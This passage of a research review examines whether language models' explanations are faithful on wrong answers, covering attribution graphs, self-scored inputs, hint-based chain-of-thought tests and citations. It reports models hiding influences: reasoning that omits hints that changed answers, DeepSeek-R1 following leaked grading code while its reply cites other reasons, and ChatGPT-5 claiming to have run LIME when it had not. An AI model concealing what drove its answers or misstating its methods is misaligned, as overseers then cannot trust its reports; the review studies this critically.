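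*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied answers that a model bases on retrieved documents. For each of three question sets, the researchers compared attribution graphs for 500 right and 500 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B. The graphs of wrong answers had shorter paths and fewer connections, were more fragmented, and spread influence over less of the text. A single node was also more likely to dominate them. A detector trained on the graphs was on average 11.5% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was right.

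Guo and colleagues call the wrong answers "unfaithful", but another language model had sorted the answers only by whether they were correct. Their detector therefore finds errors rather than unfaithfulness in either sense of the word.

### Prediction without explanation

The shape of an attribution graph can predict an error without explaining it. The classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained uses counts and averages, not the meanings of the features, so it can flag a step without identifying what went wrong. Its inputs also include the model's confidence, but that can't account for most of the result, because confidence alone scored only about 62% on arithmetic.

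A more serious doubt comes from where Zhao and colleagues drew each graph, which was at the last token of the finished step. A graph drawn there traces what the model is about to write next, not the wrong number it has already written. When they drew the graphs just before the step began, the score on arithmetic fell from 92.5% to 86.0%. They suggest that the signs of a flawed computation are complete only once the step is finished, but the classifier might also be detecting how the model responds to a mistake already in the text.

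In the code study, the labels might have made detection easier. GPT-4o graded the code line by line, and once one line broke the task's requirements, it had to mark every later line wrong too. Wrong lines therefore tend to come late in a program, where the model has more text to read and more features are active overall. A classifier could beat chance just by estimating how far into the program a line comes. The study's classifier improved from about 80% to nearly 92% as programs grew from 10 lines to 30, which would fit this explanation. He et al. instead attribute the rise to richer internal activity in longer programs. They don't include a detector that sees only the line number, which would help decide between the two explanations.

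Guo and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers but did not match the questions for difficulty. The wrong answers probably came from harder questions on average, so some of the differences between the graphs may reflect difficulty.

Guo and colleagues interpret the shallow graphs as evidence of shallow reasoning. But a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches an error node, because error nodes have no incoming edges. If the features captured less of the model's activity on wrong answers, the graphs would look shallower and more fragmented even if the model had computed just as much. The graphs would then predict wrong answers because they explain those answers poorly. Guo and colleagues do not report how much influence came from error nodes, so their results can't rule this out.

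The depth of a graph also depends on how researchers build it. On the same model and prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path length of 2.3 steps with a transcoder that spans several layers and 3.7 steps with a separate transcoder for each layer.

He and colleagues define a ratio that could help show whether more of a model's activity goes unexplained when it makes errors. It divides the influence from error nodes by the influence from features. They treat a high ratio as a sign that the model relied on "opaque heuristics". But the ratio measures what the transcoder failed to capture, so a high value may equally mean that the explanation is poor. They don't give typical values for right and wrong lines. Zhao and colleagues also fed the influence of error nodes into their classifier without reporting averages for right and wrong steps. Both teams therefore computed roughly the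 numbers needed for this comparison.

These graphs also don't isolate why the model preferred a wrong token to the right one, because a single graph can combine the reasons for several candidates. Both teams traced up to ten of the most likely next tokens together, enough to cover 95% of the probability.

### Correcting an answer by changing a feature

Interventions provide stronger evidence than classifiers, because they test whether a feature affects the output. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, Llama had to compute 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers found a highly active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 and reached the right answer, 147.

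This is good evidence that the feature contributed to the mistake. But a multiplication feature in the last layer is very close to the decision to write "Multiply", so naming it adds little to a description of the output. The experiment doesn't show why the model lost track of the brackets, which would be more useful to know.

In their second example, Zhao and colleagues corrected an error by amplifying a feature. The problem was −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model correctly reached 41, but then subtracted it from −1 and got −42. They suspected that the model had failed to treat the minus sign as multiplication by −1. When they amplified a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

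The amplification is weaker evidence about the cause, because a strong enough multiplication signal might make the model multiply regardless of why it had subtracted. It would help to know whether the same change made the model multiply in steps where subtraction was right, and whether amplifying unrelated features ever fixed the answer. Zhao and colleagues present the two cases as a proof of concept and give no success rate.

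He et al. describe a similar repair in a program that searches a sorted list. Gemma wrote "high = mid" where the program needed "high = mid - 1", a mistake that can make the search run forever. Suppressing one feature corrected the line. The paper describes this feature as a "greedy matching" heuristic, but the repair supports only the claim that the feature influenced the line, because suppressing it would have had the same effect even if the description were wrong.

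Guo and colleagues tested an intervention on 667 questions whose documents included both useful and distracting passages. In the early layers, they increased attention among the question's words and reduced attention to the documents. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 questions. They do not report how many wrong answers the intervention corrected or how many right ones it made wrong. They also used the same question set to find the pattern that the intervention targets.

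The intervention also acts on a part of the model that attribution graphs don't explain. The graphs take as given which words the model attends to, and trace only the information that passes between them. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that a feature next to "(B)" favoured "B", but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. If the model had picked 1865, a graph might have shown only that a feature next to "(C)" favoured "C", which would not have explained the mistake.

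### Concepts built into the model

A concept bottleneck model avoids some of these problems because its concepts are part of its design. One part of the network turns the input into scores for named concepts, and another part computes the answer from those scores alone:

concept scores = g(input)

answer = f(concept scores)

For example, a bird classifier might score a photograph for "crest" and "black wings", and then calculate

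4 × crest − 4 × black wings.

The model answers "cardinal" if the total is positive and "tanager" if it is negative. Suppose a photograph of a tanager gets 0.9 for "crest", because a twig behind the bird's head looks like one, and 0.6 for "black wings". The total is 1.2, so the model wrongly answers "cardinal". Setting the crest score to 0 brings the total to −2.4 and corrects the answer.

In this design, the concept scores are f's only input, so they must have determined the mistake, just as they determine correct answers. But this guarantee covers only the step from scores to answer, and the scores don't reveal the twig.

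The names of the concepts can also mislead. Cardinals in the training photographs might often appear at bird feeders, and the network might then learn to raise the crest score whenever it detects a feeder. This is called leakage, because the score carries information about something other than the concept it is named for. Suppose the network gives a crested bird a crest score of 0.9 at a feeder but only 0.5 in a forest. A cardinal in a forest that gets 0.6 for "black wings" then has a total of −0.4, and the model answers "tanager". The crest score is low because there is no feeder, even though the crest is clearly visible. Raising the score to 1 corrects the answer, so a developer who trusted the name might conclude that the crest was hard to see and collect clearer photographs of crests, when the model needs more photographs of cardinals in forests.

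Correcting the concepts therefore can't show that their names are accurate. Adding a feeder to the photograph would be a better test, because the crest score would rise even though the crest hadn't changed. Correct concepts also don't guarantee a correct answer. If a tanager's wings are hidden, both accurate scores are 0, and the model has no basis for choosing.

Some models let part of the computation bypass the concepts. Steerling-8B, the language model with built-in concepts described earlier, puts whatever its concepts don't cover into a remainder. From a large remainder on a wrong answer, as from a large error node, a developer would at least learn that the named concepts don't account for that answer.

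### Names and descriptions in plain text

A feature's name can be wrong even if the numbers attached to it are right. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they could check each feature against every sum in a given range, and they found that they had made many mistakes when naming features from example passages. For example, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

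Both names fit when a model correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. If it answers 94, the wrong name implies that the model had already worked out the last digit and then failed to write it. With the right name, the feature shows only that the model had registered which digits it was adding, so the mistake could have come in the next step. A naming error that makes no difference on right answers can therefore misdirect the search for the cause of a wrong one. Ameisen and colleagues expect naming to be much harder for features related to refusals than for addition, because nobody can list every possible input that involves a refusal.

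Other tools use a language model, rather than a fixed list of features, to describe internal activity in ordinary sentences. These descriptions could cover things that no single feature captures, but the describing model may use its own knowledge to fill gaps with what is usually true. Suppose a tool examines the activity behind the answer "Austin" and reports that the model first identified the state as Texas. Anyone could guess that from the question. If the model had answered "Houston", the tool might give the same description even if the model had never represented Texas. Such invented content would mislead readers most when the answer is wrong, though they would be least likely to notice it when the answer is right.

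A simple check is to have another language model describe the likely reasoning from the prompt alone. Anything in the tool's explanation that also appears in this description could be a guess based on the prompt. A stronger check would adapt the experiment that changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If researchers replace the model's Texas activity with California activity, an accurate tool should report California, even though the prompt still mentions Dallas.

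## Models that score their own inputs: a record-matching experiment

Asking a model which parts of its input mattered would take much less work than tracing its features. Teofili and colleagues had three language models score the parts of their input while deciding whether pairs of database records described the same thing, a task called entity resolution. They also ran outside explanation methods on the same models and compared the results on right and wrong answers. Claude's own scores looked far less faithful on its wrong answers, while the outside methods looked equally faithful on both. However, the test seems to measure whether the model's answers are correct rather than whether they change, which can make a faithful explanation look bad when the model is wrong.

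### Two cameras

In one example, the first record lists a Nikon D850 with a full-frame CMOS sensor and the second lists a Nikon D750 with a CMOS sensor. The model classifies them as not matching. Its attribution scores might be 0.8 for "D850", 0.6 for "D750" and 0.1 for "Full-frame". It also generates a change that would reverse the result, such as replacing "D850" with "D750".

Teofili and colleagues tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets, which included electronics, beers, restaurants and invented books. The models explained their answers by scoring both whole fields and single words. Of the three prompts, the plain one described the task and the two kinds of explanation, the step-by-step prompt also asked for reasoning, and the worked-examples prompt added ten solved pairs with explanations. None of the prompts specified how to calculate the scores, because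 the researchers wanted to see what the models would produce without a prescribed procedure.

### Swapping in values from other records

CERTA, one of the outside methods, explains a decision by changing the input rather than by using the model's own explanation. For the two cameras, it looks for other listings that the model does match with the second camera. It copies values from those listings into the first record, one or more fields at a time, and runs the model again.

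Suppose CERTA finds ten such listings. Copying only the model name changes the answer to "match" nine times, and copying only the sensor changes it three times. The model name was involved in 9 of the 12 reversals, so its score is 0.75, and the sensor's is 0.25. CERTA chooses which change to propose by how often each one worked, so it proposes copying the model name, which worked in nine of ten attempts. CERTA never uses the correct answer.

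The drawback is that every altered record requires another call to the model. Teofili and colleagues therefore built a hybrid called ELLMER. It collects the model's own scores under all three prompts, keeps the fields that most often rank near the top, and runs CERTA or another outside method on only those fields. The saving is up to a factor of ten according to the abstract, and a factor of ten to a hundred according to the results section.

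### The removal area and the reversal rate

To test attribution scores, Teofili and colleagues removed the top 10% of features from each pair of records, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%. After each step they asked the model again and calculated

F1 = 2 × matches found / (2 × matches found + false matches + missed matches).

They plotted F1 against the share removed and took the area under the curve. As in other deletion tests of this kind, a small area counts as good.

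The researchers tested the proposed changes by making each one, asking the model again and counting how often the answer reversed. A higher reversal rate is better.

In the table, a positive correctness gap in either column means the explanations are better on right answers. A lower removal area is better, so its gap is the area on wrong answers minus the area on right ones. The overall areas are averages over the ten datasets for scores on whole fields.

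| Explanation | Removal area, all answers | Gap in removal area | Gap in reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, plain prompt | 0.21 | 0.471 | −12 points |
| Claude, step by step | 0.23 | 0.480 | 13 points |
| Claude, worked examples | 0.18 | 0.090 | 11 points |
| ChatGPT-5, all prompts | 0.15–0.24 | 0–0.05 | near 0 |
| Llama, all prompts | 0.21–0.32 | 0–0.05 | near 0 |
| CERTA, all models | 0.03–0.04 | near 0 | near 0 |

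ELLMER had no noticeable gap either. Teofili and colleagues conclude that the quality of outside explanations depends little on whether the answer is right, and that Claude may be rationalising its answers after the fact. They also suggest that hard pairs may cause both wrong answers and less coherent scores, but they didn't compare right and wrong answers on equally hard pairs.

### The removal area on wrong answers

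F1 depends on the correct labels. If every answer in a group is wrong, the model has correctly identified no matches, so F1 starts at 0. Removing the fields that caused a mistake may then correct the answer and raise F1, which makes the explanation look worse.

Suppose a model wrongly answers "no match" for four matching pairs of records. One explanation lists the fields responsible, and removing them changes three of the answers. Removing the irrelevant fields listed in another explanation changes none.

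| | Faithful explanation | Useless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| F1 against the correct labels | 0.86 | 0 |
| Share of original answers kept | 25% | 100% |

A lower score should mean a better explanation in the last two rows. The useless explanation gets a perfect score when measured against the correct labels, but the faithful one scores better, as it should, when both are measured against the model's original answers.

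Teofili and colleagues probably used the correct labels. They describe the curve as showing prediction performance, and they took the measure from *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), which tracks how far a model's performance on its task falls. They don't mention switching to the model's own answers when they separate right predictions from wrong ones. The choice matters little over a whole dataset if most answers are right, but on errors the correct label and the model's answer always differ. *LEMON* (2021), which introduced another of the outside methods, argues that explanations of record matching should reflect the model's behaviour, whether correct or wrong. A removal curve based on the correct labels does not test whether explanations do this on errors.

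This means that Claude's published gap of 0.471 is compatible with opposite conclusions about its scores. An area can't be negative, so the area on wrong answers was at least 0.471. If the curve used the correct labels, Claude must have found many matches after the removal that it had missed before. The fields it scored highly would then often have been responsible for its wrong answers, although removing random fields might have had the same effect. If the curve used Claude's own answers, the same area would mean that most of its mistakes remained after the removal and that the scores were poor.

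The lack of a gap for CERTA is also hard to interpret. Its overall area of 0.03–0.04 means the models found almost no true matches once CERTA's top fields were removed. Perhaps they answer "no match" whenever important fields are missing. If so, matches they had originally missed would stay missed, and F1 on the errors would stay at 0 whether or not CERTA had found the cause of the mistakes. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) also warns that faithfulness scores for text classifiers can depend on how a particular model reacts to masked inputs.

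### Reversals are a cleaner test

The reversal rate avoids this problem because it compares the new answer with the model's own earlier one. On this measure, Claude's gap between right and wrong answers was much smaller, and its direction depended on the prompt. Under the plain prompt, Claude's proposed changes reversed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. The reversal rate therefore gives no consistent evidence that Claude explained its mistakes worse than its correct answers.

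The test is limited, though, because someone could reverse any "no match" by copying the whole second record over the first, without knowing why the model gave that answer. CERTA also had an advantage, since it builds its proposals from changes that have already reversed the answer. Its reversal rate was 100% on every dataset, so the rate could not differ between the model's correct and incorrect answers.

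ELLMER provides some indirect evidence about the models' own scores. With CERTA, it too reached 100% on every dataset, including on wrong answers, although it started its search with only the half of the fields that the models' scores favoured. If those scores had been useless on mistakes, the search should sometimes have missed the fields that mattered. But half the fields is a large share, and ELLMER selects them by pooling the scores from all three prompts, then adds more if their total score is too low. The result therefore shows only that the selected fields usually included a relevant one, not that the scores ranked the fields correctly.

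### How many mistakes?

Teofili and colleagues don't state how many wrong answers the comparison included or give confidence intervals for the gaps. On the restaurant data, all three models had a perfect F1, so there were no mistakes to explain. For FakER, an artificial dataset with more than 100 fields per record, one can estimate from the F1 scores and the 150 true matches among its 350 pairs that ChatGPT-5 made about three mistakes, Claude about 20, and Llama between 44 and 61.

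With 20 mistakes and a reversal rate near 80%, the 95% margin of error is about ±18 points, which is larger than any of Claude's gaps on that measure. Some of the other datasets are much larger and probably produced more errors. But if the published gaps are simple averages over datasets, a dataset with three mistakes counts as much as one with hundreds. The researchers repeated every experiment five times and found little variation, which shows that the results are stable for these pairs but not that they would hold for others.

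The improvement from worked examples is uncertain for a related reason. Teofili and colleagues suggest that the examples tie Claude's explanations more closely to the records. However, Claude gives its answer and explanation in the same response, so changing the prompt can also change which pairs it gets wrong. The gaps of 0.471 and 0.090 may therefore come from different sets of mistakes.

Some of the published figures for overall quality also look wrong. For whole fields, Teofili and colleagues report identical reversal rates for ChatGPT-5 and Llama in all 30 combinations of dataset and prompt. For the outside and hybrid methods, Llama's 40 removal areas for whole fields are the same as its 40 for single words. Independent measurements would hardly ever match so exactly, so some columns were probably copied by mistake. The gaps appear in a separate chart, and nothing indicates that the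 same mistake affected them, but the duplicates are a reason to check the underlying data.

### No gap can mean equally poor explanations

As with some of the circuits, a gap can be small because the explanations are poor for both right and wrong answers. So the near-zero gaps for ChatGPT-5 and Llama don't show that these models explain their mistakes well. Under the plain prompt, Llama's removal area was 0.29 and ChatGPT-5's was 0.23, both worse than Claude's 0.21 and far worse than CERTA's.

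Other results make Llama's scores look especially doubtful. If a model can identify the fields that decided its answer, it should usually give high scores to the fields it proposes to change. Under the plain prompt, those fields accounted for 73% of the total score for ChatGPT-5 and 43% for Claude, but only 6% for Llama. This checks consistency, not faithfulness, since two explanations can agree and both be wrong. Still, when a model gives low scores to the fields it proposes to change, either the scores or the proposed change is probably a poor guide to what decided the answer.

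All three models also gave field scores that barely correlated with their word scores. When the researchers ranked the fields by their average word score, the rank correlation with the ranking from the model's own field scores was below 0.1 on average for every model and prompt. CERTA's correlations were higher, but still only 0.15 to 0.35, so some of the disagreement may come from comparing fields with words rather than from the models' inability to score their own inputs accurately.

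### Asking the models how they had calculated the scores

In a preprint of the paper, Teofili and colleagues also describe an experiment that the published version leaves out. After a model had explained its answer, they asked it for the exact procedure behind its scores. They collected 20 responses from each model, half about invented books and half about invented car parts.

ChatGPT-5's responses usually stated that it had run LIME, and even quoted LIME's weighting formula, but nobody had run the model on the altered inputs that LIME needs. Several responses described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders" or attributed them to a rule of thumb. Llama's responses described many different scoring methods, even for records from the same dataset, including word similarity, word counts and setting every score to zero.

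Claude wrote that it had followed a rule of thumb inspired by LIME but had not run LIME itself. It gave positive scores to fields where the records disagreed and negative scores to fields where they agreed, with larger scores for fields it treated as more telling. It described this rule in all 20 responses.

If Claude did use that rule, its scores would make more sense for "no match" answers than for "match" answers. Fields that disagree are plausible reasons to say that two records don't match, but the rule also gives those fields the highest scores when Claude says that the records do match, even though they counted against that answer. A gap between right and wrong answers could then appear just because one group contains more "match" answers than the other.

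The experiment doesn't establish Teofili and colleagues' claim that the models' inability to carry out a proper attribution procedure is a root cause of their unreliable scores. A model could in principle report which field had influenced it without running LIME, and it could apply a clear rule and still name the wrong field. Claude's account is also a self-explanation, and its consistency makes it plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful. One could test it by checking whether the rule predicts Claude's scores on new pairs of records.

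## Stated reasons tested by changing the input or the reasoning

Claude's account of how it scored database records is hard to check because nobody knows what determined the scores. Researchers can get around this problem by adding a hint to the question, or a false step to the model's reasoning, and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, they know at least one thing that helped produce the new answer, right or wrong, and can check whether the model's stated reasons include it.

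### Hints towards wrong answers

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) describes two versions. In one, the prompt began with solved multiple-choice examples whose options had been reordered so that the right answer was always (A). In the other, the prompt suggested an answer. Both could lead the models to wrong answers, which the models then justified with plausible reasoning that did not mention the reordering or the suggestion.

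Those models wrote out their reasoning only when asked. Later "reasoning models" learn in training to write long chains of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of these models by asking each question with and without a hint. They then kept the cases where the hint switched the answer to the hinted option. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues point out that this study did not examine right and wrong hints separately.

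*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models using only hints that named a wrong option, so nearly every answer that a hint changed was an error. The 498 questions came from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning relied openly on the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

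The table breaks these errors down by hint. The last column comes from a second method, which searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and used three other language models to judge the cases where it found none.

| What the hint claimed | Errors | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
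| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. The phrase search counts any mention of the hint, while Sonnet judged whether the reasoning depended on it. A model that mentions the professor's view, says it will solve the problem itself and then argues for the professor's answer passes the phrase search but may well fail Sonnet's test. Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first between the two methods, although Young writes that the ranking of models stays stable. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), argues that such rates aren't objective properties of a model.

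Comparisons between studies are also unreliable. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier 39%, but Young used a different judge and more explicit hints. The hint about unauthorized access even included an instruction to use the information.

### Hints towards right answers

The most direct comparison of right and wrong hints comes from a 2026 Redwood Research post, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, which reran the experiment by Chen, Benton and colleagues on 30 models. All 30 acknowledged hints more often when the hint was wrong, by a median of 34 percentage points. The correctness gap is therefore negative here, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found for most of their circuits.

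A likely reason is that a wrong hint usually conflicts with what the model works out on its own, so the reasoning has to refer to the hint to reach the hinted answer, whereas a right hint can lead the model to a sound argument that makes sense without the hint.

The comparison is difficult because a hint can change an answer only if it differs from the model's own, so right hints work only on questions that the model first got wrong. Most models had just 14 to 63 such questions from MMLU. Models also sometimes switch to the right answer when asked again without a hint, which can make the measured rate of acknowledging right hints too low. Suppose a model switches to the right answer on 50 questions after a right hint, but would have switched on 20 of them anyway. If its reasoning acknowledges the hint 15 times, the measured rate is 30%, but the fairer rate is 50% because the hint changed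 only 30 answers. The Redwood team therefore asked each of these questions five times without a hint and dropped those that the model ever got right. The median difference fell to 19 points, but its direction stayed the same in all 30 models.

In a separate check that counted any mention of the hint, whether or not the reasoning relied on it, the difference was 21 points. Applying both corrections at once might shrink the difference further. An automated research system ran the experiments. The team could not reproduce the original figures for DeepSeek-R1. The post's author is about 85% confident in its basic conclusions.

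Cornish and Rogers found a much larger difference, but it may not be a difference in faithfulness. They gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with a "dev note" stating that the correct answer was (A). R1 mentioned the note in its reasoning on 94.6% of the 299 puzzles where the note was wrong, and on 1.4% of the 146 where it was right. These rates cover all answers, not just those that the note changed. R1 solved all but one of the puzzles without a hint, so a correct note mostly confirmed the answer it would have given anyway, and leaving it out was not clearly unfaithful. Correct notes still had some effect, since R1 rechecked its work on 45% of those puzzles, compared with 62% when there was no note.

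The 31 puzzles where the wrong note changed a right answer to (A) are more informative. The note appears in the reasoning for 30 of them. In one, R1 worked out that the second bird from the right was the raven, which made (B) correct. It observed that the developer's note conflicted with this, and answered (A).

Marioriyad and colleagues gave GPT-4o competition mathematics problems without answer options and found that it rarely mentioned correct hints. When a line marked as restricted data contained the right answer, accuracy rose from 17.5% to 70.8%, but the model's reasoning mentioned the line in only 3.1% of responses. The hint must have supplied about half of all the answers, so the model mentioned it for at most around 6% of those answers. When the line contained a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 10.0% and mentions to 1.1%. GPT-4o already failed most of these problems without a hint,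 so we can't tell from these figures how many errors the wrong hints caused or how often the model mentioned them in those cases.

GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, which may matter. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models describe the cues that influence them much more reliably than other models do.

### What a mention or an omission shows

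A model's reasoning can produce its answer even if it leaves out a hint that influenced the reasoning. For example, a hint towards (B) may lead a model to read an ambiguous word in the sense that favours (B), then argue from that reading to its answer without saying why it chose the reading. The post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* explains many omissions this way. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments in which unmentioned hints changed answers through the written reasoning. It also found that models mentioned hints far more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings, when they were allowed to generate more text.

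Mentioning a hint in the reasoning doesn't settle whether an explanation is faithful either. In one of the Redwood runs, DeepSeek-R1 had to decide what doctors should do about an 87-year-old woman who refused insulin. The prompt included what looked like leaked grading code, which gave the answer as (B), asking a court to appoint a guardian. In its private reasoning, R1 returned to the code several times but kept concluding that the doctors should respect the refusal, option (C), and it ended on that answer. In its reply, R1 then chose (B), arguing that a patient with no family needed an independent assessment, and did not mention the code. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the case faithful because the reasoning had cited the code, while the older Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful. Someone who read only the reply would have seen a plausible reason for a wrong answer, but not the code that probably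 caused it.

Young's data suggest that this is common. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this systematic suppression, which may be too strong. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so some replies may have been too short to explain anything.

### Citations attached afterwards

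Many systems retrieve documents and cite them in their answers. A citation is also a stated reason, since it implies that the information came from the document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) explain in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* how a citation can be correct and still unfaithful. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but it is unfaithful because the model did not use the document to produce the answer. The output would look the same if the model had taken the answer from the document.

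Conversely, a model can misread a document, give a wrong answer, and cite that document. The citation is incorrect because the document doesn't support the statement, but it identifies where the mistake came from, which is what a developer needs to know. Wallat and colleagues would not call this citation faithful, because their definition requires that the document both influenced the statement and supports it. Under that definition, citations will look less faithful when a model has misread a document, even if they identify the true source of the error.

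To test for citations attached afterwards, Wallat and colleagues gave real users' questions and five Wikipedia passages to Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents. They took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it at the end of a different passage and ran the model again. The pasted phrase states no fact, so a model that cites it is probably just matching words. The model cited the altered passage in:

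- 12% of cases when they had chosen the passage at random
- 57% when the model had earlier rated the passage relevant but not cited it
- 55% when the model had earlier cited the passage for something else

Wallat and colleagues measured how often pasting a phrase into a passage led the model to cite it. That doesn't show how many of the original citations the model attached after arriving at its answer, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. A more direct test would change the relevant fact in the cited passage. If the passage now named Munich as the capital and the model still answered "Berlin" and cited it, the answer almost certainly didn't come from that passage. They propose a requirement of this kind but don't test it, and they don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

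### False steps planted in the reasoning

Researchers can also alter the reasoning instead of the question. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started with questions that Gemma-2 9B had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They replaced one step with a false one, for example by changing a number or confidently asserting a wrong option, then deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the false step, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

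| Task | Accuracy on unaltered questions | False step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The planted errors carried through more often on harder tasks. The type of error doesn't explain this pattern, although the mathematics problems had altered numbers and the other tasks had false statements. When Jia and Mu altered numbers in harder, multi-step arithmetic, 64.5% of the errors carried through. Among the MMLU subjects, which all used the same format and the same kinds of false statement, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

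The exact rates are less certain. Two people reread 500 of the continuations. In the randomly chosen part of that sample, they found that the error had carried through in 0% of the mathematics cases, 15% of the MMLU cases and 24% of the hard reasoning cases. The automatic labels had given 44% for hard reasoning. The order of the tasks is the same, but the difference between MMLU and hard reasoning is much smaller.

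The pattern also varies between models. Llama-3.1 8B followed the false step in 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5% of cases on the three tasks. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%.

When a model ignores a false step in its written reasoning and still answers correctly, the reasoning is a poor account of how it reached the answer. The text might contain "3 × 4 = 17", for example, while the model continues as if the product were 12. This happened mostly on easy tasks. The text had more influence on the answer on hard tasks, where a model also makes most of its own mistakes. Written reasoning could therefore be more faithful on wrong answers than on right answers to easy tasks.

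However, the experiment can't measure that difference. Jia and Mu started only from reasoning that had reached the right answer, and they judged that a false step had mattered if a wrong answer followed. Nearly every wrong answer in their data is therefore a faithful error by design.

A model's later explanation may omit reasoning that affected its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted thoughts, rather than false steps, in models' reasoning. One was that the model should leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. As the title indicates, such thoughts changed what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose them.

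### Explanations that help predict other answers

The experiments described so far check whether a model's stated reasons mention one known cause of its answer. Mayne and colleagues instead measured how much a model's explanations of its own answers help other models predict its answers to slightly altered questions. For GPT-5.2, the predicting models were right 72.5% of the time without its explanations and 82.1% with them. That gain of 9.6 percentage points is about 35% of the largest possible gain, 27.5 points.

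Most of the questions came from real records, such as those of patients who might have heart disease or employees who might leave their jobs. The altered question used another record that differed in at most two details, so the test did not depend on strange inputs or on misleading a model with a hint. Averaged over the 18 models, the gain was largest on diabetes (42.8%) and smallest on moral dilemmas (6.0%).

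Much of the gain from explanations may not depend on self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model for the same answer. For the leading GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five model families, the substitutes achieved roughly 88–95% of the original gain. The models may reason alike, so that one model's explanation also fits another, or any sensible explanation of an answer may help people and models predict the next one. The models' own explanations still had a small but consistent advantage, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

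These averages combine right and wrong answers. In an initial experiment, explanations helped more when the model expressed higher confidence. If the models are usually more confident when they are right, their explanations may be less useful on errors, but this evidence is indirect.

All the datasets except the moral dilemmas have correct answers, so one could directly compare how much explanations help observers predict a model's right and wrong answers. The comparison would need some care, because an observer can often predict a right answer just by solving the problem. Suppose observers without explanations predict 85% of a model's right answers and 55% of its wrong ones, and explanations add 9 percentage points in both groups. The same 9 points would be 60% of the possible gain on right answers (9 of 15) but 20% on wrong ones (9 of 45).

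### From planted errors to natural ones

Hints are unusually easy to report because the prompt states them in words, while the causes of natural errors may be harder to report. When a model answers "110 cm" because 110 is much larger than 1.2, nothing in the prompt tells it to rely on that cue. A model that nearly always mentions the professor might still be unable to describe the cue, so a high acknowledgement rate on planted errors doesn't show that its reasoning is faithful on natural ones. A low rate is more informative, because if the reasoning often omits a cause stated in the prompt, there is little reason to trust it to reveal a subtler one. However, models may omit some hints for reasons that don't apply to ordinary mistakes. Chen, Benton and colleagues found that models acknowledged hints from illicit sources less often, though Young found the opposite.

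A false step planted by a researcher can affect the answer only through the text, whereas one the model writes itself may share a hidden cause with the answer. Suppose a model writes that 36 + 59 is 94 and then answers "94". The written step may have produced the answer, or a single faulty calculation inside the network may have produced both. A researcher could test this by changing the step to 95 and having the model continue. If it still answered "94", the written step probably didn't cause the error. Jia and Mu's method would allow this test, but they altered only reasoning that had led to right answers.

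Detectors of unfaithful reasoning have the same limitation if they are trained on examples that come from hints. Such a detector could learn to recognise the signs of a followed hint and miss the mistakes that a model makes without one.

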